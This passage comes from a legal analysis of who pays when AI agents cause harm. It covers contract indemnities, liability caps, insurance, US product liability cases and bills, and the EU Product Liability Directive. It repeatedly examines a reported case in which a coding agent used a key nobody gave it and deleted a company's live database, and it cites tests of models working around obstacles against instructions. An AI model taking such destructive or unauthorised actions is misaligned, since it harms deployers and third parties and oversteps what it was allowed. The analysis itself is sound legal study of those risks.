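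The builder would reply that it used the model to book classes and that the hack departed from that use. The policy's sentence about agents favors Anthropic, but the indemnity depends on the customer's or its users' "use of the Services in violation" of the policy, and an arbitrator could decide that nobody had used the model to hack anything. A furniture shop whose agent volunteers advice on treating burns would face the same dispute, since the policy requires a qualified person to review treatment recommendations and the shop never planned to give any.

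Prompt injection makes it unclear which claims the clause covers. Anthropic's terms define inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. When an agent opens a hostile web page, the builder's software submits the page's text to the model, so the injured person's claim is arguably "related to" the builder's inputs, even though the builder was also a victim. That reading would extend the clause to almost every claim, because a model does nothing until it receives an input. It is more sensible to limit the clause to complaints about the input itself, such as private data the customer had no right to send. Courts often resolve an ambiguity against the contract's drafter, but Anthropic has its customers agree that neither party counts as the drafter.

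A customer that breaches the contract can also lose its own protection. Anthropic's IP indemnity applies only to use that follows Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, excluded claims arising from the customer's failure to comply. The May 2025 agreement has no such exclusion for claims about the service itself, but OpenAI still withdraws the output indemnity if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A customer that breaks OpenAI's usage rules also loses its protection against paying for OpenAI's indirect losses, such as lost profits. Losing the IP indemnity matters little for out-of-scope behavior, since the indemnity would not have paid anyway. The customer may also have to reimburse the developer without limit, which is more serious.

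### A $2 million loss, claimed from either company

Suppose an application builder sells an agent that manages freight bookings. The builder paid the model developer $60,000 over the past year, and their contract caps each side's liability at one year's fees. The agent cancels a shipment nobody asked it to touch, and a manufacturer waiting for the parts loses $2 million. The manufacturer has no contract with either company. Assume it can prove a valid claim against whichever company it sues, which is far from certain when the loss is purely financial.

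If the manufacturer recovers the $2 million from the builder, the builder will want the developer to contribute. The developer's IP indemnity does not apply, so the builder has to allege a breach of contract or a wrong such as negligence. At best it recovers $60,000, or 3% of the loss, and bears the rest. Suing for negligence or strict product liability instead of breach of contract would not help under terms like Anthropic's, where the cap expressly applies to both.

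The builder might not recover even the $60,000. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost revenue and lost data. OpenAI does warrant that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so a builder could bring a claim if they don't, and it does not cap its liability for gross negligence. Both companies send such disputes to arbitration, so a court would not ordinarily decide them.

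Suppose the manufacturer sues the developer instead and wins. The cap and the arbitration clause do not bind the manufacturer, because it never agreed to them. Two companies can give up their own rights by contract, but not someone else's. Customers who accepted the deployer's terms may be in a weaker position, although consumer law often restricts which rights such terms can take away.

The developer therefore pays $2 million and claims under the builder's indemnity. Under OpenAI's wording, the indemnity appears to apply as long as the claim relates to the builder's application. Under Anthropic's, the developer has to connect the claim to the builder's inputs or to a breach of the usage policy. If the indemnity applies, the builder owes the whole $2 million plus the cost of the defense. If it doesn't, the developer can still seek contribution for the builder's share of the fault, but the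 cap applies to both companies and probably limits that claim to $60,000 also.

| What happens | Developer bears | Builder bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder pays the manufacturer, then claims from the developer | At most $60,000 | At least $1,940,000 |
| Developer pays, and the indemnity applies | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Developer pays, and the indemnity does not apply | At least $1,940,000 | At most $60,000 |
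| Developer pays, the indemnity applies, but the builder has only $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |

The second row may overstate the developer's protection if the developer was itself at fault. Anthropic gives up the indemnity to the extent that the outsider's allegation arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, willful misconduct or breach of the agreement, but these exceptions don't mention ordinary carelessness. But courts in California and some other states are reluctant to read a generally worded indemnity as covering the indemnified company's own active negligence, so a builder could argue that it should not pay for claims caused by a badly trained model.

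The fourth row is probably the more realistic outcome, since a company that spends $60,000 a year on a model may well not have $2 million. An indemnity from a small builder therefore gives a large developer little protection against an outsider's claim. The cap can also hurt the outsider, even though it leaves the outsider's rights intact. If the manufacturer can prove its claim only against the builder, and the builder has $500,000, the builder can get at most another $60,000 from the developer, so at least $1,440,000 of the loss goes unpaid.

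### Clauses written for agents

Companies can negotiate terms better suited to agents. HHQ recommends that a deployer obtain an indemnity from its system supplier for losses that arise when the agent acts outside its instructions or assigned protocols. The firm argues that a supplier would resist covering every loss because the agent's behavior often depends on prompts that the deployer and its users write. Under the narrower indemnity, the deployer bears losses caused by its own instructions, and the supplier bears those caused by the agent ignoring them. HHQ also suggests warranties that technical safeguards exist, which a supplier can give more safely if the model developer has given it a matching warranty.

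This seems a fair rule for dividing losses, but "out of bounds" is hard to define, as HHQ's own example shows. A retailer's agent handles refunds. A customer returning a cracked washing machine mistypes the order number and enters that of another customer who bought a washing machine. The agent cancels and refunds the second customer's order, and approves the first customer's return without a refund. The supplier can argue that the agent stayed within bounds, since it processed a refund for a valid order under the retailer's policy and the error was in the input. The retailer can reply that refunding an order its owner never asked to return is plainly out of bounds. HHQ doesn't say which of them its clause would favor.

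The PocketOS deletion would pose a similar problem. The wording of the rule on destructive commands didn't cover it, so an indemnity that depended on the written rules might not have covered the loss.

A workable clause would therefore define the agent's bounds in terms that can be checked against a log. It might list the accounts and tools the agent may use, the largest payment it may make, and the actions that need a person's approval. For the refund agent, it could add that the name on the order must match the requester's name. The supplier would pay if the agent exceeded those bounds, unless the deployer had changed the settings. Such a clause would be easier to apply than one that refers to the agent's "purpose", but it would miss harmful actions that nobody thought to list. Advice is especially hard to cover this way, because a log records what the agent wrote but not whether it strayed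 outside its subject.

A supplier's willingness to sign depends on what it can recover from its own suppliers. If the freight company's builder had promised its customers up to $1 million for out-of-bounds actions, it could still have recovered only $60,000 from the model developer. A cautious builder will promise less, and some builders promise less than the model developers do. IPsoft's *Generative AI*, a software provider's AI terms, excludes infringement claims over outputs from the provider's coverage and requires customers to follow the terms of the third parties behind its AI features. A deployer that buys on such terms must follow the model developer's restrictions but may not benefit from its indemnity. The EU's AI Act requires written agreements between some companies in the chain but leaves many of these terms for them to negotiate.

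### Insurance

Insurance could fill much of this gap, and the contractual view relies on it. A builder that cannot survive a $2 million loss can still accept the risk if an insurer will cover it for a few thousand dollars a year. HHQ tells deployers, with good reason, to check that their policies cover harm from agents.

General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and they commonly exclude lost electronic data. Cyber policies often require a security failure, so they may not cover an agent that deletes a database using a valid token, with no attacker involved. Professional liability policies for technology companies are a better fit for financial losses. But many liability policies exclude obligations that exist only because the insured company agreed to them, and the builder's indemnity to the model developer may be one of these. The builder could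 then be covered if the manufacturer sues it directly, but not if the manufacturer sues the developer and the developer seeks indemnity for the same claim.

Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from liability policies, while some have begun to cover AI failures. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Two companies with similar policies can therefore have different cover, depending on whether their insurers use the exclusions. In 2025 the insurance firm Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for AI products that perform worse than expected. This cover suits a chatbot whose accuracy gradually falls better than it suits an agent that works normally all year and then makes one disastrous mistake.

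Insurers also find the risk hard to price. The 1-in-1,000 chance in the payments example is invented, and a real builder would struggle to estimate its own figure. Tests such as those by Qu and colleagues do not give a yearly accident rate. This weakens the argument that companies can price the risk, but the difficulty applies to every company in the chain and does not show that the model developer could price it any better.

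### Standard terms and small firms

The main objection to settling responsibility by contract is that small firms do not negotiate. A startup accepts a model developer's terms by clicking a button or using the service, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. The published terms largely support the IMDA working group's worry about stronger companies. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, a contract for shops that supply product listings, limits OpenAI's total liability to $1,000 and requires the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

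Caps based on fees make this worse. A builder that spends $6,000 a year on a model can recover at most $6,000, and one that spends $6 million can recover up to $6 million, yet a single mistaken deletion might cost both the same amount. The customer least able to absorb the loss or spread the risk has the lowest cap. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 million costs a small builder only $2,000 on average, but the loss would put it out of business. A developer with thousands of customers could treat such losses as a fairly predictable expense.

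In the developers' defense, the cap also protects small customers, because outside the indemnities the developer cannot recover more than a year's fees from them. A startup may prefer a cheap model at its own risk to an expensive one with a guarantee, but standard terms rarely offer that choice. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms let a customer pay extra for a higher cap, and switching to a competitor does not help much when the terms are so similar. Large customers can ask to negotiate their own terms, so the contractual view fits them much better.

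In 2023, several large AI companies promised IP protection without any new law requiring it, apparently because business customers wanted it. If enough large customers insist, developers could also agree to an indemnity for agents' out-of-bounds actions, and small customers might then receive it as a standard term. This may not happen, though, because a copyright claim over training data concerns a choice that the developer alone made, whereas an agent's mistake usually also involves the builder's settings and the deployer's permissions. The developers' most recent changes, to Google's indemnity and OpenAI's rules on agents, also gave customers more responsibility.

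Courts and legislatures can also intervene. English law, for example, lets a court refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability limit in a business's standard terms, and California law does not let a company cap its liability for deliberate harm. Two US proposals, the AI LEAD Act and a product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute, would ban some of these clauses. Where no such rule applies, a small builder's best protection may be to promise its customers no more than it can recover or insure, which leaves more of the loss with the deployer.

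## The view that the model developer should answer as a manufacturer

Under the standard terms, a builder or deployer bears most of a loss even when the model's poor training caused it. On the manufacturer view, the model developer should owe compensation directly to the injured person, as a carmaker does when the brakes fail, and should not be able to use contracts to recover the cost from its customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill the advocacy group drafted in July 2026 for US states to adopt, gives the usual reasons. Developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Their customers carry the liability but can do little to test the model or prevent the harm.

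A developer can also correct a fault for every customer at once. Crane could have moved a token out of one agent's reach, but Anthropic could protect every company in PocketOS's position by training its next model not to use keys that nobody gave it. This is a strong argument, but the developer's control has limits. A bad update reaches every customer as fast as a good one, and customers who want an agent to work unattended may not want a model that keeps stopping to ask. Qu and colleagues also found that the agent product's design affected overstepping more than the choice of model did.

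US product liability law already lets people sue a manufacturer they never dealt with. The claimant must show that the thing was a product, that it had a defect, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A claim against Anthropic over the PocketOS deletion could fail at any of these steps, and the last is probably the hardest.

### Whether AI counts as a product

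Product liability covers products but not services, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property. Ideas and words generally don't qualify. In 2002, for example, a federal court in Connecticut refused to treat a video game as a product when a mother claimed that it had inspired a player to stab her son.

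The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued in 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

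Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. She distinguished the ideas in the conversations from the design of the app, which did not confirm users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. She drew on a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product after a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. Conway also said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case.

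The ruling has limited value as a precedent. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only that Garcia could try to prove them. She refused to send the ruling for an early appeal, and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as a clear rejection of the argument that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the chatbot's status as still open. The order supports the first reading for claims like Garcia's, but it binds no other court.

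Later cases have not settled the question. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits claiming that OpenAI's ChatGPT caused psychological harm, the National Law Review reports. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026), but Mondaq's article found no ruling yet on duty, defect or causation. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss another suit, over a murder-suicide, but the argument he rejected was about a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI has since asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product" (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts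 ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

A claimant may not need to show that the model is a product, because negligence applies to services too. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. Whether the model counts as a product matters most to a claimant who cannot prove negligence.

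All these AI cases concern what a chatbot told someone. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a command, so a court could hear a claim over the deletion without treating ideas as a product, and the free-speech defense would be much weaker. Both problems would return if a furniture shop's agent gave bad advice about a burn. However, a builder such as Anysphere pays for access to a model that runs on someone else's servers, which looks more like a service than a phone app does. Electricity may be the best analogy, since customers also pay for what they use and never receive the equipment that produces it.

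### Whether the PocketOS agent was defective

Courts use two main tests for a *design defect*. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A customer who asks a coding agent to do a routine job in a test environment surely doesn't expect it to erase the live database. But many courts reserve that test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge, and Anthropic would say that they can't judge the safety of its model.

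The other test weighs a product's risks against its benefits and usually requires a *reasonable alternative design*, a feasible change that would have reduced the risk. For a model, that change would mostly be different training. Anthropic's own tests contain evidence for both sides. In the graphical-interface tests, earlier models had followed instructions not to work around obstacles, but Opus 4.6 often had not. A claimant could cite this as strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because Anthropic had already sold one. But Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor in the coding tests, which are closer to what happened at PocketOS.

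The claimant must also show that the alternative would probably have prevented this deletion. The tests by Qu and colleagues show that the choice of model matters, but a lower average rate doesn't prove that another model would have stopped in this case. Anthropic could also answer that the obvious alternative was an approval step in Cursor, which Anysphere controlled. A design claim against Anthropic is plausible, but one against Anysphere would be easier to prove.

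A product can also be defective because the manufacturer *failed to warn* of a risk it knew about or should have known about. Anthropic's published test results make this claim difficult, but they help a claimant who alleges a design defect, because they show that Anthropic knew of the problem when it sold the model. A claimant alleging failure to warn could still argue that a long technical report is a poor way to warn a car rental software company. But Conway noted in *Garcia* that under Florida law, a person who did not read a warning, or already knew the risk, cannot blame the injury on the lack of a warning. Crane would have to show that a clear warning, such as "this model may use any key it finds", would have led him to look for stray tokens.

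Manufacturers must also allow for *foreseeable misuse*. Leaving a working token in an unrelated file is careless, but a company that sells models to programmers should expect it. Crane's mistake would therefore probably reduce PocketOS's compensation without defeating the claim. A jailbreak is foreseeable too, but a user who deliberately removes the model's restrictions has a much weaker claim than one who forgot about a file.

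### When the only loss is money

The *economic loss rule* is the largest obstacle to a claim over the PocketOS deletion. Product liability mainly compensates people for bodily injury and damage to property other than the product itself. If a product causes only financial loss or damages only itself, most US courts limit the owner to contract claims. The Supreme Court adopted this rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where ships' turbines had damaged only themselves, and many state courts have followed it.

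PocketOS could argue that its database was "other property", because it was not part of the model or of Cursor. This argument depends on whether data counts as property, and courts disagree about that. Even if it does, PocketOS has little property damage to claim for, because Railway recovered the data.

The rental businesses have a harder case, because they did not own the database. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected similar claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes. California makes exceptions where the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, but a car rental firm in another state would struggle to show one with a model developer that had never heard of it.

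Current product liability law is most useful to people whom an agent physically injures, for example while controlling a machine. It helps much less with lost data and mistaken payments, which are more likely when an agent does office work.

### Companies that supply only a part

Two further rules protect companies that supply only part of a product. Under the *component-parts rule*, a company that sells a sound part is not liable for a defect in the finished product. *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a California jury instruction, gives two exceptions. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the injury. It is also liable if it helped integrate the part into the product and the integration created a defect that caused the injury. The Restatement's version, which the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001),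 requires the supplier's participation to be substantial.

In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, claimants blamed deaths on a generator. The trial court had found that Fuji, which made only the engine, owed the victims no duty. A model developer would argue that it is in Fuji's position, because it sold a sound general-purpose model and Anysphere built the product that ran commands without asking. The comparison works only if the model was sound. If a tendency to guess and proceed is a defect in the model, the first exception applies and the parties must again argue about alternative designs. Fischer (2002), a law professor, wrote that decisions about component suppliers often seem "confused and contradictory", so a developer should not rely on the rule too heavily.

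Garcia used the second exception against Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and provided computing services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Google's denial that it made any part of the app. The ruling offers little guidance on ordinary sales of access to a model, because the app's founders had come from Google and later returned to it under a $2.7 billion deal, and Conway stressed that Google had tailored its services to their company.

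She contrasted this with an earlier case about car seats, which their maker had designed together with the carmaker, Saturn. The court held that this alone was not substantial participation. A developer that sells the same model to everyone participates less than the seat maker did, while one that sends engineers to a customer to tune the model and decide which tools its agent may use participates considerably more. This discourages developers from helping builders make their agents safer, because doing so carries more legal risk than only publishing documentation.

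The *sophisticated-intermediary rule* is narrower and concerns only warnings. It comes up when a supplier sells to an expert buyer that is better placed to warn the final users. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), in which William Webb, who had been exposed to asbestos products, sued Special Electric, a supplier of raw asbestos. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), the supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the danger, and must reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Special Electric lost because it had not shown that it "actually and reasonably" relied on its buyer, Johns-Manville, to warn people like Webb (HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*).

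Anysphere is clearly an expert buyer, and Anthropic's published test results probably satisfy the first part of the defense. The second part is less certain, because relying on Anysphere for warnings may not have been reasonable if Anthropic knew that Anysphere was advertising guardrails against the danger Anthropic had disclosed. A contract term requiring builders to pass on specific warnings would strengthen the defense, but it would not help against a claim that the model was badly designed.

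### Published specifications as evidence

A claimant's task would be easier if the developer had written down how its model was supposed to behave, as OpenAI has in its Model Spec. Since a revision in October 2026, the Spec has put faithfulness to human intent first, within OpenAI's limits, and has treated instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. An agent that deletes a database nobody asked it to touch has plainly fallen short of that standard.

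This could matter because US law recognizes a third type of defect, the *manufacturing defect*, in which a product departs from its intended design. The usual example is a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness or propose a better design. If the Model Spec is the intended design, every serious departure from it starts to look like a manufacturing defect.

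A court would probably treat a model's tendency to act outside its role as part of the design rather than as a manufacturing defect, because every customer receives the same model with the same tendencies. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, makes one unit differ from the others on the production line. The court could still use OpenAI's Model Spec as evidence that the company considered restraint important and achievable, although OpenAI would reply that the Spec describes a training goal rather than the model it has built.

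The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would weaken that reply. It defines a product's design as its "intended or known material characteristics," including unexpected behaviors. A specification would be evidence of what the developer intended, and a system card of what it knew.

The other possibility is an *express warranty*, a factual statement or promise about a product that binds the seller. In ordinary sales law the statement has to be part of the bargain, and general praise and statements of ambition don't count. "The model asks before deleting data" might qualify, but a commitment to respect people's intentions is probably too vague. OpenAI's customers have a better argument under the documentation warranty in their contract. If the Model Spec counts as documentation, an agent that departs from it could put OpenAI in breach,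 though the liability cap would normally apply.

The AI LEAD Act would go further here too. It counts any "material, positive statement" or description as a warranty and does not require the claimant to have bought the product or read the statement. That could discourage developers from publishing the detailed specifications that outsiders use to judge whether a model is misbehaving. Treating specifications as evidence of design rather than as promises would reduce that risk.

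### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would create a federal claim against AI developers and remove several of these obstacles. It treats every AI system as a product. Section 101 makes a developer liable on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, and a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer had no contract with the claimant. Both this bill and the Future of Life Institute's still require a defect.

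Harm under the bill includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer block the rental businesses. But they may still be unable to sue, because section 301 gives that right only to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals, even though the title of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The bill defines "person" to include companies, but section 301 does not use that word. This looks like a drafting mistake, but a court might apply it as written.

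The bill is also unclear about when a claimant must prove an alternative design. A claimant who alleges careless design must do so unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's cross-reference limits this requirement to careless design, but the sentence containing the requirement also refers to products that are "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of the strict ground. Developers would argue that the requirement covers both grounds, and claimants would argue that it covers only careless design.

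Section 102 treats a deployer as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, so carelessness is not enough. PocketOS did neither, so if a rental business sued both PocketOS and Anthropic under the bill, section 302 would require the court to dismiss PocketOS from the case if PocketOS asked, as long as Anthropic could pay. The rental business could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim against PocketOS, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

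Section 302 also allows the deployer to be held liable for everything the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, but this right is worth little in practice because it usually arises only when the developer cannot pay or be reached. If a small clinic runs an agent on a free model from a foreign laboratory with no US presence, and a defect in the model causes a $90,000 loss, the clinic could owe the full amount without having been at fault. The bill requires foreign developers to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits, but a laboratory that only posts its model online might ignore this. Making the deployer liable protects the injured person well and gives deployers a reason to choose suppliers that can be sued.

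Under section 201, a developer could not enforce contract terms that waive a deployer's rights, restrict where the deployer can bring a claim, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The freight builder's $60,000 cap against a $2 million loss would probably be unreasonable, though the bill does not define the word. The bill also does not directly address promises to indemnify the developer.

The bill's greatest weakness for agents is that it has only two roles, developer and deployer. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, which includes both Anthropic and Anysphere. Section 302 covers how a developer and a deployer share liability, but not how two developers do.

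The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, though lawmakers may still pursue the idea after that. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft contained very similar rules for developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

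The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with the two-developer problem by specifying who counts as the manufacturer. The manufacturer of a frontier model, which the bill defines by broad abilities and the potential to cause serious harm, is the company that developed it. If several companies trained or enhanced the model, they are all manufacturers. A company like Anysphere would be a deployer or distributor if it only built a product on someone else's model.

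| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Federal | State |
| Who answers as the maker | Whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | The developer of a frontier model |
| Proof of a design defect | Usually a reasonable alternative design | The state's existing tests, plus evidence on controls, safety procedures and testing |
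| Purely financial loss | Included | Depends on the state's product law |
| Deployer's position | Dismissed if the developer can pay, unless the deployer modified or intentionally misused the system | Liable with the developer if it helped cause the harm |
| Customer's promise to indemnify the developer | Not mentioned | Void |

Both bills move responsibility to another company after a large enough change to the model, though their tests differ somewhat. Under the Institute's bill, the developer must prove that such a change caused the harm.

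The bill's list of evidence on defects suits agents better than the AI LEAD Act's general wording. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, given how fast it acted and whether the result was reversible. A nine-second deletion would count heavily against a product that let the agent run unattended. But it might count less against the model developer, because Anthropic could say that its model supports approval steps and that Anysphere decided when to use them. The bill also requires developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and lets a court assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. This would help claimants more than most of the bill's other provisions, because the developer otherwise holds nearly all the evidence.

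The bill would help the rental businesses less, because it makes a frontier model a product under each state's existing law, which normally includes the economic loss rule.

In the freight example, the developer pays the manufacturer $2 million. Under terms like OpenAI's, the developer could recover all of it from the builder. The bill would void that indemnity, so the developer could seek only the part that matches the builder's share of the fault, which would be $800,000 if a court set that share at 40%. The bill would also void terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum" for claims, a phrase that may cover liability caps or only clauses about where to sue. If it covers caps, the builder would lose the $60,000 limit that would have protected it where no indemnity applied.

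### A model with thousands of uses

Developers can reasonably say that they do not know what their models will be doing, because other companies choose each agent's job. A manufacturer has to guard against foreseeable dangers, and no developer can study every job its customers will invent. OpenAI makes a related argument in Florida, that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

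Supporters of this view reply that it is enough for the type of harm to be foreseeable. In *Garcia*, Conway asked whether the companies had created a general risk of harm and were in a position to control it, and found that the allegations met that test. Anthropic needed to foresee only that a coding agent would sometimes meet an obstacle and find a key it was not supposed to use, and its own tests and usage policy show that it had thought about both problems. It did not need to know about car rental software in particular, because using someone else's key without permission is wrong in any business.

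The reply is much weaker when an action is wrong only because of the agent's role. Advice on treating a burn is useful from a first-aid agent but out of scope for a furniture shop's agent, and the model has no way to identify its role unless the builder's instructions make it clear. If the instructions didn't mention medical advice, it makes more sense to sue the builder. If they clearly forbade it and the model gave the advice anyway, the claim against the developer is much stronger, because every customer needs a model to follow clear instructions.

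## The view that every maker in the chain should answer jointly to the injured person

A claim against a model developer easily turns into a dispute about whose part failed. Anthropic can blame Cursor for deleting a volume without asking, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, can blame the model for guessing. An outsider who lost something has no means of settling that dispute, and on the joint view she should not have to. Every company that made a defective product or part owes her the whole loss, and the companies, which hold the logs and test results, work out their shares afterwards. If one of them is bankrupt, the others absorb its share, which seems fairer than leaving it with someone who never chose to do business with any of them.

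The EU has adopted this view for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (December 9 in the original text, before a May 2026 correction). Its 1985 predecessor already made manufacturers jointly liable, but lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market earlier, so a European harmed by the Cursor version that PocketOS used would probably have to rely on them.

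### Which companies count as makers

Under the directive, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, so the American argument over hosted software does not arise. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, list AI systems as an example of software and treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

A company is also a manufacturer if it has a product made for it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on one. A furniture shop that puts its own brand on a bought-in service agent could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, while a shop that openly runs another company's agent is only a deployer. The directive does not cover deployers as such, but an injured person can still sue one for negligence because national fault-based claims remain available.

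A model will usually be a *component*, which the directive defines as any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected with it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction under the AI Act, which regulates an agent separately from the outside model it uses, and the two often have different providers. A model that runs on the developer's own servers can still be a component, because the term includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and a coding agent can't do much without a model.

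The builder is liable for the model only if it had *control* over the model's integration, meaning that it connected the model or consented to someone else doing so. A builder that offers a menu of models clearly meets this test, but one that only lets users plug in any model they like probably doesn't, because neither making a connection possible nor recommending a brand counts as consent. A user harmed by a defect in a model they plugged in themselves would have to sue its developer, treating the model as a separate product.

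These rules make the builder easier to hold liable than the developer. The builder is responsible for its own work and for any defective component within its control, so a claimant need only show that the agent as a whole was unsafe. To recover from the developer, she must still work out which part failed, because she has to show that the model itself was defective and made the agent defective. The directive's rules on disclosure and proof make this easier.

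If a maker is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are liable too. This matters because many models come from American and Chinese companies. A distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, becomes liable if it cannot identify a responsible company within a month of the injured person's request.

Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A builder that puts such a model into a commercial product is solely liable for the model's defects. A laboratory that gives a model away and also sells access to it may not be exempt, since a court could treat the free release as part of its business.

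### Defects, and the component maker's defenses

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large may reasonably expect. The claimant doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so Anthropic could not rely on having published its test results. Foreseeable use includes ordinary lapses of concentration, and leaving a token in the wrong file looks like one.

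A court also considers how the company presented the product, so Cursor's advertised guardrails would raise the level of safety that people could expect from it. If a company sells a separate tool whose only purpose is to block dangerous commands, the tool's failure to block one counts as evidence of a defect.

The rule that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists gives manufacturers some protection. A claimant could not win just by showing that an earlier Anthropic model had followed instructions more reliably.

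Bad advice is harder to fit into these rules because, under the recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A furniture shop's agent that gives bad advice on burns looks similar. The customer would reply that the newspaper only printed what a columnist wrote, whereas the agent composed its advice by running software that should have kept to furniture. That is probably the better argument, since under the recitals software can cause damage through its execution, but no court has yet applied the new directive to an agent.

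Under a defense written for component makers, a model developer escapes liability if it proves that the agent's defect is attributable to the agent's design or to instructions the builder gave the developer. Anthropic would use the first part if Anysphere had let a sound model delete data without approval. The second part suits a developer that trained a custom model to a builder's specification. A system prompt doesn't fit the second part well, because the builder gives the prompt to the model, not to the developer. A court would more naturally treat a bad prompt as part of the agent's design.

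The directive does not explain how this defense works when the model and the agent's design both contributed to the defect, which the tests by Qu and colleagues suggest is common. If any design fault by the builder excused the developer, joint liability would rarely apply. It makes more sense to excuse the developer only when the defect is due entirely to the agent's design.

The *development-risk defense* covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. A developer whose tests had revealed the tendency that caused the harm could hardly use this defense. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but not when the defect lies in software they still control, including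 updates.

### Why PocketOS would have no claim

Only a natural person can be an injured person under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

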